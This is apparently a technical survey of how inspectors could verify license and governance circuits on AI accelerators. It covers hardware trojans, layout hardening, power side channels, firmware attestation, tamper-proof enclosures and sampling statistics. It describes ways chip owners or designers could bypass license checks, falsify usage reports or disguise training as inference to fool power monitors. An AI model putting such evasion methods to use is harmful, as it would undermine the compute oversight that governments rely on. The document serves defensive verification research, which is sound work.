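This trojan would not bypass a license circuit that controls an accelerator's arithmetic units, but it could falsify a usage report. Suppose a chip reports which model it runs by calculating a short code from the parameters as they arrive. With the trojan, the code would match the original model even though the chip ran the altered one. A trojan that did bypass the license circuit could use the same two-step approach. If the owner programmed its trigger after the inspection, no test input could activate it before then.

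### What might reveal the trojan

Warnecke and colleagues consider detection "hardly possible." The designer or a supplier may have added the trojan, so there may be no golden chip to compare against, and the company that would normally verify the design may be the attacker. They see reverse engineering as the only option. An inspector would have to image every layer, reconstruct the netlist and then recognize a malicious function in an unfamiliar circuit. They think a state could afford this, but not for large numbers of chips.

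The researchers also mention comparing the accelerator's answers with those of the same model running in software, which could expose wrong predictions but not the pattern that causes them. The comparison may be more useful than they suggest if the inspector checks the network's exact scores for each type of sign, not just its final answer. The trojan replaces the parameters for every image, with or without the pattern, so some scores would probably change on ordinary images too. But the inspector would see no difference until the attacker had programmed the trojan, so a verifier would have to keep recomputing samples of the chip's work after installation.

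### Hardening layouts at 7 nanometers

If only the foundry is suspect, the designer can try to leave no room for a trojan. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested this. Four teams, with 23 designers in total, hardened the layouts of six cryptographic circuits. Three attackers then tried to insert 36 trojans, six per circuit, each adding less than 0.5% to the number of standard cells. The contest used a freely available 7-nanometer design kit from Arizona State University and the chip designer ARM, and nobody manufactured the chips.

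The defenders shrank the layouts, filled gaps with working cells, and rearranged cells to break up the remaining space. In the densest layout, cells occupied almost 95% of the available sites. The attackers used a standard industry procedure for changing a finished layout. They removed unnecessary buffers and replaced oversized gates to make room, then used software to place and connect the trojan. In its most aggressive mode, the software could also move existing cells.

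This mode fitted every trojan into every hardened layout, but the results usually broke a manufacturing or timing rule. After the contest, the attackers improved their methods and tried all 36 trojans on the layouts of the three best teams. Across these 108 combinations, the contest methods had produced one layout without violations, and the improved methods produced 18. Each attempt took tens of minutes. The attackers estimate that they could raise the share of violation-free layouts to 84% by fixing violations by hand. They base this estimate on trial repairs and a rule of thumb about which layouts are beyond repair.

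Knechtel and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers were wrong to think a sufficiently dense layout leaves no room for trojans. Their results also weaken the case for relying on layouts like those in *TroLLoc*, because one of the four teams used similar locking gates and its layouts did not keep the trojans out either. A verifier still has to examine the finished chip, even if its layout is dense.

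The contest did not test whether an inspector would find the trojans afterward. Knechtel and colleagues acknowledge that tests of the finished chips might expose them. The aggressive mode could also make a trojan easier to see under a microscope, because every cell that mode moved would no longer match the original layout.

### From benchmark circuits to data-center chips

The largest circuit in the contest had 263,618 cells. An H100 has enough transistors for roughly 20 billion simple gates, about 76,000 times that number. A trojan does not have to be larger in a larger chip. The DPU uses about 37,000 lookup tables (the FPGA's small blocks of programmable logic) and 90,000 one-bit registers, so a trojan with 0.24% as many elements would have about 300. If each took 100 transistors in a custom chip, the trojan would have 30,000 transistors, which is somewhat fewer than the license circuit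 has and about 0.00004% of the number in an H100.

The clock and voltage of a modern GPU also vary with its load. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, ran a small language model on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The clock ran at 2,565 megahertz when the model processed 32 inputs at once and at 2,865 megahertz when it processed 128. The power that gates use for switching is proportional to the clock frequency f and the square of the supply voltage V:

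P ∝ f × V²

Raising the clock speed by 12% and the voltage by 5% would increase switching power by about 23%. If switching normally took 400 watts, this would add 92 watts, about 18,000 times the 5 milliwatts assumed for the signature check. The verifier could hold the clock and voltage constant during a test, but normally only through firmware that the designer wrote.

Thousands of active units add noise. If n units fluctuate independently, their combined noise is √n times that of one unit, and the verifier needs n times as many traces. If they fluctuate in step, perhaps because they run the same program, the noise is n times as large and the verifier needs n² times as many traces. For 10,000 units, that means 10,000 times as many traces in the first case and 100 million times as many in the second.

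Parallel units can also strengthen the signal if they all do what the verifier is looking for. Petrie's design has thousands of security blocks. Suppose 1,000 of them could check licenses at the same time, each drawing 5 milliwatts. Together they would draw 5 watts, and the verifier would need only two traces in each state, instead of the 2 million needed for one block. This would quickly confirm that most of the blocks were there, but a few missing ones could easily go unnoticed.

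The benchmark circuits also have published designs, while much of a commercial accelerator's design is secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) tried to work out how the H100's security features fit together from driver code, patents and intercepted messages. It could not establish which of two security processors performs some of the main functions, because a talk about the chip named one and NVIDIA's patents named the other.

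They also read 4.2 million addresses through which the host computer can reach the H100's control registers. With the chip's protected mode on, 1,042 addresses still returned values other than zero or an error code. No public document explains what all of these do. To rule out a bypass, a verifier would need to know every route by which commands can reach the arithmetic units, which this kind of outside access does not reveal.

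### What measurements on GPUs can tell apart

The power draw of a data-center GPU reveals the kind of work it is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200. They recorded 17 language models during training and inference (ordinary use), plus 25 other workloads. From a single five-second recording, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were new to it.

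Almost all of the signal was below 20 kilohertz. Training stood out mainly because the GPU draws less power while it updates the model's parameters. Sampling 256 times less often lowered accuracy only from 96.6% to 94.6%.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by 28% to 69% in the examples they give. They tested a detector on each disguise after training it on only the other three. For three of the disguises, it caught at least 99% of the disguised training. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed brief updates to a small set of added parameters into long stretches of inference. The detector caught it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time with an extra rule that checked for a short dip in power.

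Other experiments recovered much finer details, but needed many more recordings:

| Measurement | Chip | What it revealed | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current in the supply cable (Gargiulo and Kulp) | H200 | Training, inference or other work | One, lasting 5 seconds |
| Probe close to the exposed die (Horvath and colleagues) | Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer | All 288 parameters in one layer of a tiny network | 100,000 to 300,000 on average |
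| Antenna 1 meter away, behind glass (Horvath and colleagues) | RTX 4090 | One parameter at a time, narrowed from 5,106 candidates to at most 12, with seven others already known | 2 million |

An earlier attack by some of the same researchers, *BarraCUDA* (2023), took about 15 million recordings over ten days on another small NVIDIA computer, according to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026). The newer attack needs fewer because it models the combined emissions of threads that use the same parameter at the same time. *HAWC-Leak* (2026), however, reports that standard classifiers struggled with the mixed signals from overlapping work on FPGA accelerators, while a model that classified in several stages was almost always right.

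A verifier could use a current probe to check that a chip without a license is not training a model. The owner cannot falsify this measurement as easily as the power readings that the chip reports through software. The probe would probably reveal a bypass that the owner was using to train at full speed, but not a dormant one. It also does not register steady currents. Gargiulo and Kulp note that the method would probably require continuous monitoring on site, and they tested only one GPU.

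The method in *Kraken* could help the verifier compare the signature check's cycle-by-cycle activity with its specification. Horvath and colleagues guessed a parameter's value, calculated how many register bits would flip for known inputs, and tested how well the prediction matched the emissions. A verifier could predict the signature check's bit flips in the same way.

Getting close enough to the die is difficult on a data-center accelerator. The researchers used an Orin Nano, whose silicon is exposed, and fixed its clock at 920 megahertz. They warn that removing the heat sink from a card like the 4090 can damage the card unless it has other suitable cooling. A probe on the supply cable is much easier to install, but the board's voltage regulators probably smooth out most of the rapid changes in power draw that reveal individual calculations.

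### Features held in firmware

All these measurements are of limited use for a feature that exists only in firmware, because the chip has the same transistors with or without it. But firmware is the most likely form for the first governance features. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes location checks and licensing in firmware to supplement export controls, but acknowledges that they would not provide perfect security.

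In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie estimated that a robust version of firmware licensing would take about six months to develop and could reach existing chips within a year. The firmware would contain the authorizer's public key.

Besides keeping a protected record of used licenses, the chip must already run only firmware signed by the manufacturer and refuse old versions, since those would not require a license. Petrie found evidence of all three features in NVIDIA's description of the H100.

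The memory that records used licenses may limit how often a chip can renew its license. The chip could burn a tiny fuse for each license used, but Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each license would have to last about 18 days. If the authorizer stopped issuing licenses, an owner who had just renewed could keep using the chip for that long.

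For a firmware feature, the verifier should inspect the circuitry that both determines which firmware runs and reports on it. This includes the security processor, its permanent boot code, the fuses and the connections through which the processor controls the arithmetic units. The boot code is normally the same in every chip of a model, so the verifier can examine it in a sample of chips. If the chip stores the code's bits as differences in doping, the verifier will need the special microscope settings described earlier.

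### Signed measurements of the firmware

The verifier can then ask each chip for attestation, a signed report of the firmware it has loaded. Gu and colleagues describe how this works on the H100:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip's fuses and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the chip starts, its permanent boot code checks the signature on the first piece of changeable firmware before running it. Each stage then checks the next.
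3. The chip combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to create a second key, which it uses to sign reports.
4. The verifier checks the chain of certificates from this second key back to NVIDIA, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate is no longer valid.
5. The chip sends a signed report with 64 records. Each contains a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the firmware or setting it describes.
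6. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values from NVIDIA. A mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

If the hardware produces accurate reports, a matching report is strong evidence that the licensing firmware is present and unaltered. A match does not show that the firmware controls the arithmetic units, so the verifier still needs the six timed tests.

A dishonest designer could build a security processor that runs one program and reports the hash of another. The fused key would be genuine and every signature would be valid. The verifier could obtain the source code, build the firmware and calculate the hashes itself instead of relying on NVIDIA's reference values. But a matching hash is only as trustworthy as the circuit that measured the firmware, so that circuit has to pass the physical inspection.

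The H100's attestation also serves a different purpose from a governance check, as part of a system that protects a customer's data from the company hosting the computer. Gu and colleagues note that the system's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the connections inside. Someone evading a license would own the chip and could attempt such attacks for years.

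A report can also become outdated as soon as the chip sends it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. If the owner exploited a bug an hour later to switch off the license check, the launch measurement would still be correct. Petrie warns that one faulty release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips that still accept it. The report should therefore include the oldest firmware version the chip will accept, so the verifier can reject chips that still accept a faulty version.

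The manufacturer can fix such bugs with an update, but can fix a flaw in a dedicated circuit only by replacing the chip. However, each update replaces the program the verifier approved, so the verifier has to review every new release. An inspection of the boot code remains valid for all chips made with the same masks.

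## Proposals for inspecting AI governance hardware

AI governance researchers have mostly discussed physical inspection in outline. The most detailed plan is in an appendix to Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The paper describes six largely independent ways rival states could check each other's use of AI, from security features inside the chips to whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The appendix discusses how a state could come to trust the hardware that does the checking.

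### From a disclosed design to a scanned chip

For a chip that the inspected state owns and operates, the appendix proposes roughly this procedure:

1. The designer discloses the parts of the design that matter for verification.
2. The verifier picks chips at random, removes their layers one by one and scans each layer with an electron microscope.
3. The verifier compares the scans with the disclosed layout.
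4. The verifier extracts the circuit, which means working out from the layout which gates it contains and how they connect. The result has to match the disclosed netlist, with no analog additions such as A2's capacitor.
5. Experts search the disclosed design for backdoors.
6. If they find one, the verifier stops relying on the chip, revokes its keys or switches to checks that don't depend on it.

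Baker and colleagues did not test this procedure. As precedent for the scanning and circuit extraction, they cite the chip industry, which already takes chips apart to investigate failures and settle lawsuits over copied designs. The microscope experiments on 28-nanometer and older chips are also evidence that the comparison with the layout can work. Even so, the appendix describes these steps as technically challenging if the verifier wants strong assurance quickly.

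The least developed step is checking the scanned layout against the designer's source code. The verifier could rerun the design software and check whether it produces the same layout, but the software may produce a different layout each time, and running it for a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Baker and colleagues found that most of the open problems on their list were getting little or no attention in early 2025. Security researchers usually trust at least one of the parties involved, whereas here the designer, manufacturer, cloud company and user might all collude against the verifier.

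The search for backdoors could use attack exercises, ordinary design tests and formal verification, which mathematically proves that a circuit has a stated property for every possible input. For the license circuit, the property might be that the counter goes up only after the circuit receives the current random number signed with the authorizer's key. The proof would fail if the signature check also accepted one secret 64-bit value, a backdoor that no practical set of test inputs could rule out.

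Such proofs take a lot of labor, so Baker and colleagues suggest them for narrow designs. They also think progress in AI might reduce the work. The license circuit is narrow enough to be a good candidate, but a proof that nothing else on the chip can speed up the arithmetic units would have to cover every route to those units.

A designer may not want to disclose any of a chip's design. Baker and colleagues reply that customers would have more confidence in an open product, and that thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading chip designs. A computer could also check a secret design and give the verifier only the result, but the verifier would need a reason to trust that computer.

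### Scanning only the security block

The designer could also take the security block from an open-source project such as OpenTitan, a public design for a root of trust (the component on which a chip's other security features rely). Experts can study such a design for years before anyone builds it into an accelerator. But Baker and colleagues warn that even a perfect copy could be a decoy, so the verifier has to confirm that the rest of the chip depends on it.

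They also suggest saving time by scanning only certain components, such as the security block, but this warning limits the value of doing so. Scanning the license circuit alone could show that it is present and that its gates and wiring match the specification, but would miss most of the enable line and any bypass elsewhere on the die.

Baker and colleagues also suggest ways to scan faster. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so the verifier could take 100 copies of the chip, grind each one down to a different layer and scan them all at once. Microscopes with many electron beams could speed up the scan of each layer.

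Scanning a whole accelerator would be impractical even with a different copy for each layer, because each layer would still take years on one microscope. The method also assumes that all the copies are alike. It can find a change in the masks, but if an attacker altered only one chip in the sample, the verifier would see just one of that chip's layers.

### When the designer is a suspect

Besides the risk of a backdoor in the design, Baker and colleagues point out two problems for a verifier who distrusts the designer. The designer normally has the authority to sign firmware, so the verifier needs a way to revoke keys that the designer misuses. The designer might also understate what the chip can do. A chip with undisclosed arithmetic units outside the license circuit's control would pass all six timed tests if the test calculation never used those units. The proposed remedy is to work out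 from the scans how many operations the chip can perform per clock cycle, and to measure the clock speed independently.

According to the appendix, this much inspection is most needed when the hardware comes from an untrusted supplier and the inspected party operates it. For its own equipment, the verifier can choose a supplier it trusts, or run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers and look for differences. This is a reason to move the governance feature off the accelerator and onto hardware that the verifier can help choose.

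### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a device, called a flexHEG. Petrie also designed the on-chip security blocks described earlier. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold each accelerator, its memory and a "guarantee processor" that sits between the accelerator and the outside world. This processor could sign reports about the accelerator's work and stop that work if the rules required it. If someone broke into the enclosure, sensors would trigger deletion of the secret keys and could permanently disable the accelerator.

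*Part II* of the same series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version with an "interlock," a component that forms the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator. The guarantee processor would enforce a license by closing this path when the allowance ran out. The accelerator could keep working on data already in its memory, but it could not send out the results.

Petrie and Aarne argue that the verifier could then treat the accelerator as a black box. A hidden trigger on the accelerator die could not open the interlock, so most bypasses there would be useless. The verifier would still have to rule out a second route for data, such as a hidden transmitter. Reporting usage would also require more than an interlock, because the guarantee processor has to determine what the accelerator is actually calculating, for example by repeating a random sample of the calculations.

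For this purpose, Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be about as powerful as one of the 192 main processing units in NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, though they say less may be enough. If its size were in proportion, it would have about 420 million transistors on the scale of an H100. Petrie's on-chip design needs almost the same amount of circuitry if a chip has 10,000 security blocks, but the two designs leave the verifier with very different amounts to inspect:

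| | Security blocks on the accelerator | Separate guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|
| Governance circuitry | 400 million transistors in 10,000 blocks | About 420 million transistors in one place |
| What else needs inspection | The rest of the die, about 80 billion transistors, for routes around the blocks | The interlock and the enclosure |
| Time to image one layer at the 28 nm rate | 3.4 years | 6.5 days |
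| Link to the accelerator's computation | Wires inside the die | Connections inside the enclosure |
| What an attacker has to defeat | Most of the blocks on each chip | One enclosure |

A separate processor's design also doesn't have to include the accelerator designer's secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing it and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. Another option is to run the guarantee logic on an FPGA, whose regular structure might make changes easier to spot. A device could also contain three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority when they disagree.

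### Securing the link

The separate design makes inspection easier but the link harder to protect. An attacker must work on the die to cut a wire inside an accelerator, whereas connections on a circuit board are much easier to reach once the enclosure is open. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that hardware added to existing accelerators may be easier to disconnect.

The evidence for enclosures comes from products that protect small cryptographic processors. In early 2025, only four devices on the market had the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. An accelerator is harder to enclose than a small cryptographic processor because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the cooling air or liquid needs a way in and out. An enclosure that only shows signs of tampering would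 be simpler to build, but someone would have to inspect it regularly.

The interlock's position also affects how much data it must handle and which traffic passes through it. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighboring accelerators and 128 gigabytes a second over its standard connection to the rest of the computer. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outside developers to start, because it handles less data and other companies can replace it. But a network card handles only traffic between the server and the wider network, so the owner could bypass the interlock through the accelerator's other connections unless the enclosure covered those too.

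Building the processor into new accelerators would give it better access, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that such accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a similar trade-off. Scattered security blocks provide redundancy but have no single protective boundary, while one enclosed processor is easier to protect but is a single point of failure. Ansari classifies both designs as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, but it monitors an accelerator from outside by measuring its power use.

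A US military project comes closer to a separate gatekeeper. The Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a planned prototype, led by Northrop Grumman, that pairs separate security hardware with a commercial NVIDIA GPU. The security hardware would confirm that the environment is safe before the GPU processes critical information. The prototype is meant to protect the operator's data, so even its success would be little evidence that an outsider could verify a limit on the operator.

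### Watching the factory

A separate processor is only trustworthy if nobody changes it during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of the flexHEG series, propose that an international body, the states themselves or both oversee production. Suppose an attacker wants to slip 1,000 altered guarantee processors into the supply. The plan would put these obstacles in the way:

- **Locked equipment.** Where feasible, the factory's machines would make only the agreed design unless the international body authorized another.
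- **Observers.** Cameras and staff from each major bloc would watch the production line.
- **Independent tests.** Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor. Random assignment to test sites would keep the attacker from steering the altered processors to a site that it controls.
- **Close inspection of a sample.** About one finished device in 1,000 would go through longer tests, including a break-in to see whether it disables itself. Inspectors would also image some or all of these devices in detail.
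- **Random delivery.** Each customer would receive a random mix of devices, so the attacker could not count on buying the altered ones.

If one in 1,000 processors has been altered, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and the inspectors would still have to notice the change. Random assignment is most effective against an attacker who alters a single batch. Detecting a change in the masks would depend entirely on whether the tests and images could reveal it.

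Aarne and Petrie judge that defeating all these measures together would be extremely difficult. This is plausible, but they don't report testing it. They propose gathering evidence by inviting teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to compromise the production process and rewarding those that succeed.

If two blocs could not agree on one design, each could build its own processor to the same specification. The device would lock whenever the two processors gave different outputs, so a backdoor in one would not be enough to get around the rules. But either bloc could shut down the other's accelerators by making its own processor give a different output. The two sides would also have to trust the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

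### Planting altered chips to test the inspectors

All these plans rely on inspectors who work carefully and report honestly. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on the forum of the blockchain research organization Flashbots, discusses how to check the inspectors. The notes concern secure processors for blockchain applications, but the problem is similar. In both cases, the manufacturer and operator may be working together, the operator has to convince several other parties, and the inspection destroys the chip.

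The participants did not arrive at a finished protocol, but they sketched how one might begin:

1. The manufacturer registers every chip in a batch on a public blockchain. The batch includes some deliberately altered chips, and the manufacturer publishes a sealed list of them.
2. A public source of random numbers selects chips for inspection. A whistleblower can also put down a deposit to name a suspicious chip.
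3. The inspectors publish their results.
4. The manufacturer reveals the list, which shows whether the inspectors found the planted chips.
5. Random numbers decide which buyer gets each of the remaining chips.

The seal could be a hash of the list together with a secret random number. Nobody could read the list in advance, and the manufacturer could not change it later without changing the hash.

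Planted chips would quickly expose inspectors who did no work, but they are less effective at exposing careless ones. A laboratory that misses one altered chip in five would still find every planted chip 11% of the time if there were 10, and about 1% of the time if there were 20. The result also applies only to the kinds of changes that the manufacturer planted, so an inspector who finds every added gate might still miss a doping change.

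According to the notes, the manufacturer would have to cooperate, which could create new opportunities for attack. Producing altered chips would also be expensive if it required new masks. It might be cheaper to alter the layouts instead of the chips, as the red team did in the microscope experiments on four chips. A verifier could give the inspectors a layout with secret changes and see whether they report the mismatches. But this would not work with a published design, because the inspectors could compare the layout they were given with the published one.

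### Proving a finding after destroying the chip

Two outcomes in the Flashbots sketch are ambiguous, and nobody can repeat the inspection on the same chip to settle them. If the inspectors pass a chip that is on the sealed list, they may have missed the change, or the manufacturer may have listed an ordinary chip to discredit them. If they report a trojan in a chip that isn't on the list, they may have found a real attack, made a mistake or lied.

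A change in the masks would be easier to prove than a change to a single chip, because a second laboratory could look at the same place on another chip. If the attacker altered only one chip, the evidence would consist of the images and whatever is left of that chip after inspection. The workshop participants wondered whether inspectors could stop halfway through and keep the rest of the chip as proof.

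Even then, the manufacturer could say that the remains came from a different chip. A working chip can prove its identity by signing a message with its secret key, but a half-dismantled one can't. The notes suggest that a hardware watermark could link the remains to the original chip, and also discuss inspecting chips in public, like a vote recount. Both ideas could be combined with a signature. Witnesses could watch the chip sign a fresh random number just before inspectors open it, then keep it in view until imaging is finished.

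### Calling chips back from the field

To check for tampering after delivery, a verifier must obtain chips that are already in use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, request the return of randomly chosen chips by serial number at short notice. The purpose is to confirm that the chips have not gone to a prohibited country, but a verifier could use the same requests to obtain a sample for inspection.

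The disruption would probably be small. In a study of 1,056 NVIDIA accelerators at a US supercomputing center, staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. Under the proposal, the bureau would keep spare chips to lend to owners during the check. If the inspection destroyed the original, the owner could keep the replacement. Short notice is especially important for a governance feature, because it leaves the owner less time to undo any tampering.

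### Funding and trials

None of these proposals reports a trial in which inspectors took apart a sample of accelerators to confirm a governance feature. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible today, but mainly means visits to data centers, factories and storage sites. Ansari also cites an auditing framework by Miles Brundage and colleagues, which includes destructive tests of hardware samples only at its highest level of assurance. They consider that level neither technically nor organizationally feasible yet.

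Funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms in 2025. Petrie and Aarne put the cost of a working flexHEG at $10 million to $100 million. This includes an estimated 10 to 40 person-years to design the guarantee processor and 2 to 10 person-years to adapt existing methods for making an enclosure that shows tampering.

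The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which commissioned the flexHEG series, opened a larger source of funding in 2026, the Scaling Trust program. The program has nearly £50 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and mainly aims to help AI agents coordinate securely. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offers teams £100,000 to £3 million each, and ARIA's *Scaling Trust FAQs webinar 1* confirms that research on tamper-resistant hardware is eligible. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists an active project called "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification," led by Edoardo Manino and Mirco Giacobbe, under a scheme that provides up to £500,000 initially. Neither the program nor the project is specifically about inspecting finished chips.

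## A combined inspection of an imagined batch of accelerators

There has been no trial to learn from, so this section uses an imagined inspection to show how the tests would work together. A verifier wants to confirm the license circuit in 10,000 new accelerators before they leave the factory. The designer has disclosed the layout of the license circuit, the enable line and the cells around them, and the verifier's experts have checked this layout against the specification. The verifier uses its own test computers, software and clocks.

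The example rests on these assumptions:

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Batch | 10,000 accelerators made with the same masks |
| Test stations | 50 |
| Time to restart a chip | 1 minute |
| Power of the signature check | 5 milliwatts, with 1 watt of noise per trace |
| Chips opened for imaging | 10, drawn at random |
| Area imaged on each chip | 1 mm², enough for the license circuit and a strip 20 micrometers wide along 50 millimeters of enable line |
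| Layers imaged | 15 |
| Microscopes | 10, each as fast as the one used on the 28 nm chip |

### The order of the tests

The verifier starts with the tests cheap enough to run on every chip. Dorschel and colleagues recommend a similar order for important chips: routine functional and electrical tests, then microscope imaging where the required assurance justifies the cost, and doping-sensitive imaging only for the most demanding cases.

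1. Run the six timed license tests on every chip, for ten combinations of arithmetic unit and number format. With the short calculation, this takes 40 seconds per chip. Then restart each chip 20 times and record its random numbers. The whole batch takes about three days.
2. Compare each chip's power draw with the signature check on and off. At 67 minutes per chip, this takes about nine days.
3. Record a fingerprint of every chip by measuring the power draw of its regions while it runs a fixed program. At an assumed 10 minutes per chip, this takes a day and a half.
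4. Draw ten chips at random, remove their layers one by one and compare the images with the layout. Each layer takes about 37 hours, so the ten microscopes finish in 23 days.

The last figure is optimistic. If an accelerator's smaller transistors required pixels half as wide, imaging would take three months.

About 2% of sound chips, or 200, would fail the on-off comparison because of noise. The verifier can measure those again, and only about four should fail a second time.

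### Measuring before destroying

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors confirm that a few randomly selected chips match the intended design. But the inspectors destroy those chips, and the customers receive the others. The fingerprints link the chips that were inspected to the chips that customers receive.

The verifier would need to measure every chip before opening the ten, because once opened, those ten can no longer be measured in operation. If they then prove genuine, at least in the area imaged, their measurements can serve as the golden reference for the other 9,990. Agrawal and colleagues proposed the same order in 2007.

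Ten fingerprints are too few to show how much genuine chips vary, but the verifier can learn this from the rest of the batch. Suppose the fingerprints divide the batch into groups of 9,000 and 1,000 chips. The verifier can open a few chips from each group. If only those from the larger group match the layout, the verifier has good reason to reject the other 1,000.

Nobody should know which chips the verifier will open until all the measurements are done. Otherwise, a dishonest manufacturer could prepare ten perfect chips, or a dishonest technician could falsify their records. Cryptographers call this "cut-and-choose", in which one party prepares many items and the other randomly chooses which to open. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends it for destructive chip imaging. The verifier should also publish a hash of all the fingerprints before the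 draw, so that any later changes to them can be detected.

### If only some chips are altered

An attacker at the foundry could use a separate mask for part of a batch. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* gives the example of a foundry that alters a few of the chips for a bank's login cards. If a share f of the chips is altered and the verifier opens n chips at random, the chance of opening at least one altered chip is

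1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips are altered, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, but a sample of ten has less than a 10% chance. Opening 300 chips would occupy the ten microscopes for almost two years and, at an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, destroy $9 million worth of accelerators.

Random sampling becomes impractical when alterations are rarer. Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015) calculate in *TPAD* that, for a batch of 10,000 chips with five altered, inspectors would have to destroy 58% to have a 99% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The figure is closer to 60%. At that rate, each altered chip has a 40% chance of escaping inspection, so the chance that all five escape is 0.4^5, or about 1%.

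Fingerprints can improve these odds if the alteration changes a chip's power draw noticeably. As in the earlier screening example, at the error rates Thummala and colleagues reported, screening would flag about 93 of 100 altered chips, along with 99 sound ones. Ten chips drawn at random from the flagged group would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one altered chip. The verifier should therefore open some flagged chips as well as the ten random ones.

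This doesn't work for a bypass of a few hundred transistors, which is too small to affect the fingerprint. The screening would flag about one of the 100 altered chips and 99 of the sound ones, all by chance, so opening flagged chips would be no better than opening chips at random.

### The chance of passing each test

A change in the masks affects every chip, so ten chips are enough to look for it. The table gives the assumed chance that a batch with each failure passes each test. An attacker would choose a version that is hard to detect, so in this example firmware imitates the omitted circuit, and the bypass is dormant and far from the license circuit.

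| Failure | License challenges | On-off power | Fingerprints | Imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted, with firmware that imitates the circuit | 100% | 10% | 100% | 1% |
| Decoy with a complete signature check | 1% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Bypassed by a dormant route among the processing cores | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weakened by a doping change that leaves 32 random bits | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
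| Hidden trigger inside the license circuit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |

A sound batch is assumed to pass every test, since the verifier can repeat measurements that fail because of noise. The figure for the weakened source is 1% because the 200,000 random numbers collected during the license challenges would have a 99% chance of containing a repeat. The other small percentages allow for mistakes and for alterations designed to look right under the microscope.

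Fingerprints are no help here because all the chips, including the ten opened ones, share the same failure.

### Combining the results

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possibility after the batch passes a test. The verifier multiplies each possibility's starting probability by the chance that the batch would pass if that possibility were true, then divides by the sum of these products.

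Suppose the verifier starts with a 50% probability that the batch is sound and 10% for each failure. After the license challenges, the products are 50 for a sound batch, 10 each for the omitted circuit, the bypass and the hidden trigger, and 0.1 each for the decoy and the weakened source. They add up to 80.2, so the probability that the batch is sound rises to 50/80.2, or 62%. The verifier then repeats the calculation for each of the other tests:

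| Condition of the batch | At the start | After license challenges | After on-off power | After fingerprints | After imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 62.3% | 70.2% | 70.2% | 82.5% |
| Omitted | 10% | 12.5% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| Decoy | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Bypassed | 10% | 12.5% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 16.5% |
| Weakened | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Hidden trigger | 10% | 12.5% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 0.8% |

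The probability of a bypass rises, even though no test found evidence of one, because the tests nearly ruled out the other failures and the probabilities must still add up to 100%. A sound batch was five times as likely as a bypassed one before the tests, and it still is afterward. Even perfect tests for the other four failures could therefore not raise the probability of a sound batch above 83%.

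The final probability therefore depends heavily on how much the verifier trusted the designer and the foundry beforehand. If the verifier had initially assigned a 59% probability to a sound batch and 1% to a bypass, the same inspection results would have given a 97% probability that the batch is sound. The extra confidence would come from the starting assumption, since the inspection provided no evidence about the bypass.

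### Repeating tests and multiplying their errors

Repeating a measurement helps when random noise caused the error, as with the 200 sound chips that failed the on-off comparison. It doesn't help against the dormant bypass, because a bypassed chip that always passes a test will also pass every repetition.

Repeated testing is almost as useless against a well-hidden trigger. A review by the Australian defense research agency DSTO describes a trigger that requires certain key presses at certain intervals. Reliably activating it by testing would take about 3 × 10^35 years, or 3 × 10^26 years with a billion testers working in parallel.

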